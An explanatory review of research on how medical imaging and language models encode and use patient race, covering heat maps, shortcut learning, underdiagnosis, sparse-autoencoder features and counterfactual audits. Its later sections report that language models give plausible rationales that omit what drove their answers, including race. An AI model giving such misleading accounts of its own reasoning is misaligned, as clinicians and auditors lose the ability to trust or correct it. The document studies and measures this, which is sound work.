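In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image models to predict patients' self-reported race, which most radiologists had assumed was close to impossible. The models could predict race from every type of image the researchers tried, and the chest models also worked on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

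| Image | Patients | AUROC, same source as training data | AUROC, other sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray | 53,073 to 90,518 in each of three datasets | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 997 | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 691 | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) | – |
| Mammogram | 27,160 | 0.81 | – |

The chest X-ray models distinguished Asian, Black and White patients, while the other models distinguished only Black and White patients. Experience with X-rays doesn't seem to give people the same ability. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a large pretrained model with three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience, on 480 chest X-rays, and reports that the model captured more demographic information than the radiologists did.

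Gichoya and colleagues looked for a simple explanation of how imaging models predict a patient's race. Body mass index alone predicted race barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55. Breast density reached 0.54, and patients' diagnoses reached between 0.52 and 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached 0.65. Dimming the brightest pixels, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUROC for Black patients at about 0.95. Models trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment could still predict race. However, a model trained on images with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which might explain part of that drop.

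Models identified race better than chance on X-rays shrunk to four pixels by four, and did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. The models also didn't depend on any one part of the image. *Reading Race*, the preprint of the study (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports results for chest X-rays cut into nine squares. Models that saw everything except one square had an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.91, whichever square was missing. A model that saw only the top middle square reached 0.88, and one that saw only the bottom middle square reached 0.60.

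Heat maps did not reveal what information the models used to predict race. Banerjee and colleagues generated maps for random patients, and five radiologists found no part of the body that the maps marked consistently. When the researchers covered the marked regions, race prediction got worse, but Gichoya and colleagues report that the AUROC stayed at 0.67 or above. The marked regions therefore carried some of the information about race. These models only predicted race, so the viewers knew in advance what information they were looking for, whereas someone inspecting a disease model would not.

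### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

The radiologists were looking at maps made with Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods. It works on convolutional neural networks, which search an image for small patterns, then for combinations of those patterns, through many layers. Suppose the model gives a score for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Grad-CAM makes the map in five steps:

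1. The network processes the X-ray. Its last convolutional layer then holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. DenseNet-121, a network common in X-ray research, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,024 feature maps of 7 by 7 squares. Each number in a feature map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in that square.
2. For every number, the software calculates the gradient, which is how fast the effusion score would rise if that number rose slightly.
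3. It averages the gradients across each feature map, giving the map a single weight.
4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds all the maps together.
5. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the small grid over the X-ray and colours it.

In symbols, the heat in square (i, j) is

heatᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

where Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and αₖ is its weight from step 3. The sum in step 4 is the reason a heat map shows where and not what. It adds up the contributions of all the patterns in a square, and afterwards nobody can separate them.

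In a hypothetical example, one feature map responds to fluid, and another responds to a texture that is more common in X-rays of Black patients. In the square over the bottom of the left lung, the fluid map is 4 and the texture map is 2. Both are zero everywhere else.

| | Weight of fluid | Weight of texture | Heat over the left lung |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
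| Model B | 0 | 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

The heat maps are identical, so a radiologist who sees fluid under the coloured patch would approve of both, although Model B ignores the fluid. Only Model B would raise the score of a patient who has the texture but no fluid.

Step 5 can hide a more serious problem. Suppose a third model gives fluid a weight of 0.5 and the texture a weight of −1. The total over the left lung is 2 − 2 = 0, so the map is blank. This model would tend to miss effusions in patients with the texture, and their maps would show nothing to investigate. A property spread evenly over the whole image is also hard to see, because it adds the same amount of heat to every square. The result is a faint tint, which disappears if the software rescales the colours from the lowest value to the highest. The experiments with the nine squares suggest that racial information in chest X-rays is spread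 widely, though not evenly.

### Do heat maps pass tests?

Even a heat map that shows only where in an image the model's output came from should depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output end and working back, and checked whether the map changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn, and checked whether the maps still looked meaningful.

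Several popular methods failed, and only plain gradients and Grad-CAM fully passed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a picture of a bird for which one method kept drawing the bird's outline no matter how many layers were random. In an example from *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a network trained on random labels recognised handwritten digits no better than by guessing, yet many methods produced sensible-looking maps of a zero. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failures to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without a model. A clinician could easily take such an outline as evidence that the model had recognised an organ.

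Passing is only a minimum requirement. Models A and B would both pass if scrambling their weights changed their maps, but the maps would still not distinguish fluid from texture.

A stricter test compares heat maps with the regions that radiologists outline. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven methods this way. Grad-CAM generally located disease best, but all seven did significantly worse than a human expert, and Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the expert on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. When a map matches poorly, it may misrepresent what the model used, or the model may have used something outside the diseased area. A good match is also ambiguous, as in the case of Model B.

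The most relevant test for an audit is whether a heat map can reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes COVID-19 and pneumonia models that learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from instead of signs of disease. If a model identifies the hospital from a metal marker in the corner of the image, a heat map may highlight that corner, and an auditor will probably understand why. But if the model relies on the contrast of the whole image, there is no specific region to highlight.

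In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training images, confirmed that the models relied on them, and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution methods, which include heat maps, also sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the model didn't use. Missing a shortcut can let a flawed model reach deployment, and flagging one the model doesn't use can lead developers to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

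### Does a disease model use race?

Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict race, which no hospital wants to do. The concern is that a model trained to detect disease also learns to recognise race and then relies on it. Banerjee and colleagues tested the first part of this concern, whether the model learns to recognise race. They took a network trained to detect disease on chest X-rays, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. The retrained network reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Black patients. They concluded that disease-detection models are likely to pick up cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

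Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) showed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* why the second part of that conclusion doesn't follow. They repeated the test on CheXpert, a set of X-rays from Stanford, and added networks that could not have learned about race from a medical task.

| What the frozen network had learned from | AUROC, White | AUROC, Asian | AUROC, Black |
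| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs, no medical images | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network trained only on everyday photographs did as well on the test as the disease model. The test therefore mostly measures how much racial information the X-rays contain and how easily a new last layer can extract it. A positive result can't establish that the original model used that information, although a negative result would have been informative.

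A network can contain information without using it. Suppose a network has two features, f₁ and f₂, that vary independently and by the same amount. A disease score of f₁ + f₂ and a race score of f₁ − f₂ use the same features but are uncorrelated. Someone could train a new last layer to recover the race score perfectly, even though that score has no bearing on the disease score.

Glocker and colleagues then looked more directly for signs that the models used race. They reduced each patient's 1,024 features to the few directions in which patients varied most, and checked whether racial groups separated along the direction that separated sick patients from healthy ones. They saw no obvious pattern, but statistical tests found some associations, including different effusion scores for Black patients, and the researchers warn that visual inspection could miss weak associations. They report no strong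 evidence that the models used race, which does not establish that the models didn't use it.

Other models may differ. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* applied the same kind of inspection to a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many images and then adapted to particular tasks. The foundation model's features separated racial groups more than a comparison model's did. According to RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), the foundation model also performed unevenly across patient groups. Researchers are still studying the difference between a model containing information and using it, including Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*.

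### Who gets a false all-clear?

The main harm feared from chest X-ray models is underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as falsely claiming that a patient is healthy. That study and others found more of it among Black patients. Glocker and colleagues asked how much of the gap came from differences between the racial groups in the test data. In MIMIC-CXR, a set of X-rays from Boston, the Black patients were on average about five years younger than the White patients and more often had no abnormal finding. The researchers resampled the test sets so that the racial groups matched in size, age and frequency of disease.

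| Share of scans | White, original | Black, original | White, matched | Black, matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal scans labelled "no finding", CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Abnormal scans labelled "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Effusions missed, CheXpert | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% |
| Effusions missed, MIMIC-CXR | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% |

Matching nearly removed the gap in false all-clears but left the gap in missed effusions almost unchanged, so the effusion gap needs another explanation. Black patients also got fewer false alarms for effusion, which suggests that the models generally gave them lower effusion scores. A separate threshold for Black patients might correct much of the gap. On CheXpert, the model was also slightly worse at ranking Black patients (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.87 for White patients in the matched data).

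The matched figures help explain a disparity but don't remove it. If a hospital's patients resemble the original Boston data, a quarter of its Black patients with abnormal scans will still get a false all-clear at this threshold, compared with about a fifth of its White patients. A committee needs the original figures to see who is at risk and the matched figures to decide what to fix.

### Many models instead of one

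Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a more worrying conclusion about race and other characteristics in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, using every combination of four findings, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, with twelve settings per method and three repetitions of each. For each model, they followed Banerjee and colleagues in measuring how well a new last layer could predict the patient's group. They also measured how much the groups differed in how often the model missed disease.

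Models that contained more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.82 for "no finding" and age. The gaps were largest for age, at up to 30 percentage points. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, also reports gaps for other kinds of image. The rate of missed cases in a model for eye disease differed by 43 percentage points between two age groups, while the gaps in a model for skin images were under two points.

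Yang and colleagues conclude that medical imaging models use demographic shortcuts. Glocker and colleagues' objection applies in part, because the amount of demographic information in a network doesn't measure how much the network uses it, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. But differences between patients can't easily explain the correlation between demographic information and fairness gaps, because every model was tested on the same images. Something about the models with more demographic information made their gaps larger. It could be reliance on a shortcut, or a training setting that strengthened the demographic signal and separately worsened the errors. Judging from the published statistics, the effusion correlation is based on only about 30 models.

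Their experiments with training methods are stronger evidence. Some of these methods penalise the network for containing information about a patient's group. When detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary models had a 20-point gap in missed cases between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Methods designed to remove shortcuts closed this gap at similar accuracy. However, that example concerns age, and such methods can change more than the shortcut.

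*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* also examines how the amount of demographic information in a model relates to its fairness, using chest X-rays and skin images. In some cases the unfairness did not come from a shortcut, so neither high accuracy at predicting race nor a gap in error rates between groups is enough to show that a shortcut is making a model unfair.

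The two main studies' findings differ less on effusion than on shortcuts in general. Glocker and colleagues found a gap for Black patients that matching didn't remove, and Yang and colleagues found a larger racial gap in models with more racial information. An auditor with limited time should probably start with effusion.

### Fairness that doesn't travel

Removing such a gap for one set of patients may not remove it for others. Yang and colleagues tested their Boston models on X-rays from other sources, across 16 combinations of finding and patient group. Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere.

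One model trained at Stanford gave false all-clears to women and men at nearly the same rate. On images from Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Nobody could have predicted this from an explanation of the model at Stanford, because the change came from the new images rather than the model.

Yang and colleagues also asked how a developer should choose a model before seeing data from the next hospital. Choosing the model with the smallest gap in the original data worked less well, on average, than choosing an accurate enough model that contained little demographic information. The test that Glocker and colleagues criticised may therefore still help to predict which models will be fair elsewhere, even though it can't prove that a model uses race. There is less evidence for race than for age and sex, because CheXpert is the only one of the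 five outside datasets that records race. At most eight of the 42 comparisons behind this finding can have involved race.

Local testing is necessary in any case, and a single measure can miss the drawbacks of making a model fairer. For "no finding", the models with smaller gaps in error rates between racial groups had larger gaps in calibration. These real models show the same conflict between fairness definitions as the ward alarm example.

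### The way the X-ray was taken

Part of the link between race and error may come from the equipment and how staff use it. William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found in two popular chest X-ray datasets that technical settings for taking and processing images influenced models trained to predict race. This influence partly reflected biases in the original clinical data. Lotter then adjusted for the settings with a calibration method that doesn't use patients' demographics, and this reduced the underdiagnosis bias that earlier research had found.

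Suppose, for example, that a hospital takes some chest X-rays with a portable machine at the bedside and others with the patient standing in the radiology department. Its model gives a false all-clear for 10% of abnormal portable images and 30% of abnormal standing images, whatever the patient's race. If 80% of the abnormal scans in group A are portable, the group's overall rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. If only half of those in group B are portable, its rate is 20%. Group B gets more false all-clears only because fewer of its abnormal scans are portable. If the hospital sets a separate threshold for each type of image so that both types have a rate of 16%, both groups will also have a rate of 16%, and the hospital doesn't need to know any patient's race to do this.

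Lotter's result is in some tension with that of Gichoya and colleagues, who doubted that differences in how hospitals take images could explain race prediction, because their models worked across hospitals and on images from single machines. Both can be right, since settings may account for some of the racial signal and something in the body, or in the images, for the rest. The part that comes from settings is more useful for a hospital to know about, because the hospital can change a threshold or a protocol much more easily than it can remove race from an X-ray.

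A heat map would have been little help in finding this, because the type of image is a property of the whole picture. A map that highlighted the lungs would look reasonable for both portable and standing images.

### Changing the image instead of colouring it

Another kind of explanation uses altered versions of an image that raise or lower the model's output. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review, describes a procedure that Lang and colleagues published in 2024. The researchers first train a classifier, for example to recognise abnormal chest X-rays. They then train an image generator called StylEx, guided by the classifier, and search automatically for the visual attributes that most affect the classifier's output. The generator produces versions of the same X-ray with one attribute made stronger or weaker. A panel from several disciplines then compares the images and proposes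 what the attribute is and why it might matter.

An altered image could show the difference between Models A and B that the heat map did not show. If the generator removed the fluid but kept the texture, Model A's score would fall and Model B's would not.

Lang and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays and to photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye. Many of the attributes were familiar signs, such as an enlarged heart, but others had nothing to do with disease. One classifier was more likely to label an X-ray abnormal if it was underexposed. Predictions of low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, were associated with eye make-up. Women have lower haemoglobin than men on average and wear more eye make-up, so the model may have used make-up as a clue to sex. An ophthalmologist looking for anatomical signs might not think of that, which is a good reason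 to include people from other fields on the panel.

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used a similar approach on five models that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Dermatologists examined the altered images and described what had changed. The models relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment within the mole, but they also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A heat map could have marked the surrounding skin, but it couldn't have shown whether the models were responding to its texture, its colour or something else.

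These findings are still hypotheses. The review notes that Lang and colleagues' method cannot establish causes, and that social and cultural factors complicate the interpretation. The generator learns from real images, in which attributes occur together, so a change that looks like exposure may also alter the apparent size of the heart, and the panel may notice only the exposure. If the training data include few Black patients, the generator may also produce poor images of them. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones, but a realistic image can still contain several changes at once.

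An altered image does not show which patients a model is less accurate for. A melanoma model that responds to the surrounding skin might make more mistakes on some skin tones, or the surrounding skin might affect its results equally for everyone, with no effect on fairness.

The panel's hypothesis is easier to test than a coloured patch on a heat map because it names a specific image property. If the panel suspects underexposure, developers can simulate lower exposure in real X-rays by known amounts, keep everything else the same and measure how much the model's scores change. The hospital can then check whether underexposed images are more common in one racial group, and whether healthy patients in that group get more false alarms. If so, staff can correct the exposure before images reach the model and count the errors again.

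## Stated reasoning and internal features in medical language models

Experts have to interpret altered images to describe what an image model seems to respond to, whereas a language model can generate its own explanation. When asked whether a patient needs intensive care, it will give an answer and a paragraph of reasons that reads much like a colleague's note, but those reasons may or may not be what led to the answer.

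A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the model writes its reasoning first, called a chain of thought, the answer can depend on that reasoning, but the model may also give the same answer whatever the reasoning says. If the model answers first, the rationale it gives afterwards can't have influenced the answer, so it is a post hoc explanation.

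Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by altering something they control, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions what they altered.

### A feature for race inside the model

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, made the change inside the model. They used the 2-billion and 9-billion parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, which are small by current standards.

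While a language model reads a note, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A single number in the list rarely means anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock:

h ≈ b + Σ zᵢwᵢ

Here h is the list of activations for one token, each wᵢ is a fixed pattern, zᵢ is how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. The autoencoders in this study had about 16,000 patterns, and their training pushes almost every zᵢ to zero for any given token. Because so few patterns are active at once, many correspond to something recognisable, such as a mention of surgery. These patterns are the model's internal features, as opposed to inputs like heart rate.

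Someone still has to work out what each internal feature stands for, and the labels can be wrong. A public database labeled one Gemma feature as references to vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in hospital notes the feature responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another language model write new labels based on clinical text.

To find features related to race, they used discharge summaries of adults recorded as Black or White. They took each feature's highest value in each summary and trained a logistic regression to predict race from those values. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to words such as "African-American". That feature alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

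The feature also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). More worryingly, it responded to cocaine use, prison, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. The researchers found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

A feature that responds to race might not affect the output, as with the chest X-ray networks that contained racial information without clearly using it. Ahsan and Wallace tested for an effect by artificially raising the feature. They gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Raising the feature increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model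 and +9 in the larger.

They then searched the models' written reasons for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial", and found none. In one example, the smaller model at first answered "no", and its stated reason was that nothing in the note suggested a risk. When they raised the feature, it answered "yes" and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. A clinician would find those reasons plausible and have no cue to suspect that race had affected the answer.

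The prompt had the model give the patient's race, then the answer, then the reasoning. The experiment shows that reasons written after an answer can leave out what produced that answer, but it doesn't test reasoning written before the answer. The feature also responds to prison and police altercations, so raising it may have made the patient seem more likely to have that history as well as more likely to be Black. The model's association between the two is a problem in itself, but the 51 and 80 points are not the effect of race alone. The comparison with White patients is also rough, because the only "white" features the researchers could find also responded to phrases like "white blood cell".

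### Turning the feature down

If raising a feature creates bias, setting it to zero might reduce it. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on a simple task, asking the models to invent a patient with a given condition. They generated 500 patients per condition and counted how many were Black.

| Condition (model) | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
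| Cocaine abuse (2 billion) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension (2 billion) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (9 billion) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Setting the feature to zero worked better than the instruction every time, but it did much worse on tasks closer to clinical work. In these tasks, the researchers wrote "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical notes and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions. The log odds of "yes" over "no" were 0.15 to 0.51 higher for Black patients. A difference of 0.51 would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into about 62%.

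They also used Q-Pain, a set of invented cases in which the patient should receive pain medication. The smaller model leaned towards treating Black patients (by 0.17), and the larger one leaned against it (by 0.20).

The researchers then zeroed every race-related feature they could identify, seven in one model and nine in the other. This made no difference in three of the five tasks and reduced the gap by only 0.05 and 0.03 in the other two. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five. In the cocaine task, the instruction overcorrected, making the model more likely to answer "yes" for White patients.

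Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in long clinical notes the model's representation of race is spread out and entangled with medical concepts. Deleting race words from nursing notes failed for a similar reason, since ordinary clinical words still indicated race. A developer could zero more features, but would eventually remove medical information as well.

### Does the reasoning follow the question?

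In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning that models write before they answer. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical exam questions and collected about 364,000 responses. In one group of tests, they changed a fact in the question, such as "acute" to "chronic", "reports" to "does not report", or the patient's age or sex. The model then solved the edited question from the beginning, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the new fact and whether its answer changed.

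The results below cover 10,615 such edits and the 11 models with openly available weights. The researchers did not store the reasoning of the other three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5).

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning mentions the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In 72.9% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit. For example, when the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute illness and chose the same drug.

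Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually not a mistake. Xu and colleagues argue that good reasoning should at least acknowledge the new fact. That seems right for the mountain sickness question, but some facts aren't relevant enough to mention. If a drug dose depends only on weight, a doctor needn't remark that the patient is now a woman. The 72.9% therefore includes cases where the reasoning sensibly left out an irrelevant fact, as well as cases where it overlooked a relevant one. A second language model judged whether the reasoning used the new fact in any wording, and produced a similar figure of 74.3%. This check accounts for paraphrases, but it still counts reasonable omissions.

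For an audit, the cases where the answer did change are more informative. These models always chose the most likely next token, which removes most random variation, so the edits must have caused nearly all the changes. The answer changed after 19.5% of edits. In about 85% of those cases, the reasoning never mentioned the new fact, so someone reading it would usually not have learned what changed the answer. That share barely changes when Meditron-7B, an inaccurate model whose answers changed far more often than the others', is left out.

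The clinicians also reviewed 75 changed answers, and both judged ten of them harmful. In one of those ten, the model reclassified a patient who seemed to have sepsis as non-urgent after a change to the patient's age or sex.

Xu and colleagues also cut the written reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, or altered numbers, then let the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy was about zero. The model could still see the question, so it may have solved it again. In another test, nine of the models answered without written reasoning and did about as well as before. For these questions, the answers seem to depend little on the written steps. But many exam questions mainly test recall, and written steps may matter more when a model has to work through a long, messy record.

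Models trained to reason at length did not reliably do better. The share of edits that registered nowhere fell to 50.9% in a version of DeepSeek-R1, but it was 79.5% in HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model.

Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning it does not drive the answer. They add that decorative reasoning can still be useful to a reader, and that they have not shown it to be misleading. Their demographic edits covered only age and sex, so the study does not show what written reasoning would reveal about race.

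Reasoning can also vary while the answer stays the same. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) changed only the patient's pronouns and found cases in which GPT-4.1 reached the same diagnosis but emphasised different symptoms or ordered its steps differently. Some of these differences could be the ordinary variation between two responses to the same question.

### Changing the stated race

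An auditor who wants to know whether stated race affects a model's answers can use a counterfactual test instead of relying on the model's stated reasoning. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this with six models and 150 medical exam questions. Before each question, they added a short description of the patient as White, Black or Hispanic and as male or female, then compared the model's answer with its answer to the question alone. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

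This figure counts a changed answer after "White male" the same way as one after "Black female", so it is not a measure of racial bias. The paper describes the direction of the changes by model, not by race. Some of the edited questions also made no sense. One introduced the patient as a 45-year-old White man and, a few words later, as a 25-year-old woman with double vision. On that question, MedGemma 27B changed its answer for both White versions and for the Black and Hispanic female versions, but not for the Black and Hispanic male versions.

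Random variation may account for much of the rest. The medical models ran at a setting that makes responses vary, and the study doesn't report how often an answer changed when the question stayed the same. That rate can be high. Other researchers found that clinical systems built on six models changed their action in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeats of an identical prompt, according to Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

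Young and Matthews measured this noise in their own audit, which covered 17 models, some in several configurations. They used six cases of acute pain written for the study and 50 from Q-Pain. Each patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and the prompt either stated this or gave only a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment, including whether to give an opioid.

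The audit found no sign that the models undertreat pain in Black patients. It was a possible risk because American clinicians tend to do so, and a model trained on their writing might do the same. Of 1,386 comparisons with a White man, none remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons in the study. Six remained significant after a weaker correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients. Beam, an open-weight model released in October 2026, rated Black women's pain 0.17 points higher than White men's. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

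The finding on pain ratings is fairly precise. On the Q-Pain cases, the data ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. The opioid results are less certain. On the six new cases, the tests of the first four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. On Q-Pain, nine of the 17 configurations offered an opioid to at least 95% of White men, so a preference for another group would have been hard to detect.

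Changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than repeating the same question did, but only by a median of half a percentage point. When the prompt gave only names, Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than White men's. Young and Matthews had used two names for each group, and nearly all of the difference came from low ratings for one of the White men, Greg Baker. If his had been the only name for that group, the result would have looked like a bias against White men.

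These results don't necessarily conflict with Ahsan and Wallace's finding that the larger Gemma 2 model leaned against pain medication for Black patients. They measured the model's preference in log odds, and a shift of 0.20 will often leave the final answer unchanged. Young and Matthews also tested newer models.

The choice of model affected the recommended treatment far more than the patient's race did. For the same White men, the share of responses recommending the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Gemma 3 recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when it ran on a commercial service than when it ran as a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. A hospital that tests one setup and deploys another has therefore learned little about the system it will use on patients.

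### Teams of models

Some clinical systems have several language-model agents discuss a case before giving an answer, in the hope that they will correct each other's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, examined what happens to racial bias in such teams. They had teams of five copies of the same model rate, on a five-level scale, how urgently emergency patients needed care. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer over two rounds after seeing other agents' decisions, and a final step combined the five answers. Depending on the arrangement, an agent could see the decisions of all the others, two neighbours, only the agent before it in a chain, or only a central hub.

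The researchers ran 120 real emergency cases through five open-weight models in all four arrangements. The versions of each case differed by one word, such as "Black" or "White". In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the Black version was treated as more urgent on average, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. In the combination with the largest gap, the Black version was more urgent in 35 of about 360 pairs of runs and the White version in 10, a net difference of 25 pairs.

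The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because random variation should favour the White version about as often as the Black one. The Hispanic and Asian versions were also more urgent than the White version in nearly every combination.

Discussion can average out mistakes that differ between agents, but here all five agents had the same tendency. Some arrangements widened the gap a little and others narrowed it, with no consistent pattern across models. With only 120 cases, differences of one or two hundredths of a level are weak evidence of which arrangement is best.

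Wang and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the final step to ignore race, or removing the race word from its input, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02. By then the agents had already turned race into ordinary urgency levels and test orders. Warning every agent about stereotypes made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. The researchers prefer to give each agent a different racial version of the patient, which brought the agents' decisions much closer together when all of them could see one another's answers. A simpler remedy is to remove the race word from every agent's input. This makes the two versions identical, so the gap disappears, and accuracy hardly changed.

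In an extra experiment, two of the models wrote a rationale for each decision. The Black and White versions ended with different urgency levels in 62 of 720 pairs of runs, and none of the 1,983 rationales behind those decisions mentioned race. In some pairs the difference was presumably random, so a rationale that left out race was correct. But if the usual lopsided pattern held, race must have caused the difference in others, and the rationales don't show which.

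The harm is harder to judge because the models' use of race would, on average, get a Black patient seen slightly sooner. Wang and colleagues argue that this is still unfair, because urgent care is limited and unnecessary tests carry risks. The models were about equally accurate for both versions, measured against the urgency levels in the hospital's records. But if those records have label bias against Black patients, a model that raised their urgency might be correcting it.

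### Race without the word

All three tests change only a race label or a name. Real notes often contain no label to change, only details correlated with race. Young and Matthews list dialect, address, insurance and social history among the cues they didn't test. They also cite an audit of emergency triage in which models made harmful changes to patients' priority because of psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, but not because of race, language or insurance.

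If a model wrongly lowers the priority of patients whose notes mention homelessness, it will do more harm to a group whose notes mention homelessness more often. Swapping the race label would not change the model's output, so a test based on that swap would not detect the bias.

Internal features could help an auditor choose which words to test. In the Gemma models, words about cocaine or prison activated the same feature as "African-American", even in a note that never stated the patient's race. An auditor could add or remove those words and check whether the model's answer changes. A changed answer wouldn't necessarily be a fault, because these words, unlike a race label, may be medically relevant. A history of cocaine use, for example, can properly affect treatment.

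The studies also tested older models than the ones hospitals can now buy. Their proprietary systems include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of the current flagship models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The results may not carry over to newer models, which could do better or worse. A hospital can't examine the internal features of a model that it reaches only through a company's servers, but it can run a counterfactual test on the model and repeat the test whenever the version changes. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 in total for responses from commercial services.

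## Experiments with clinicians: do explanations help them catch a wrong model?

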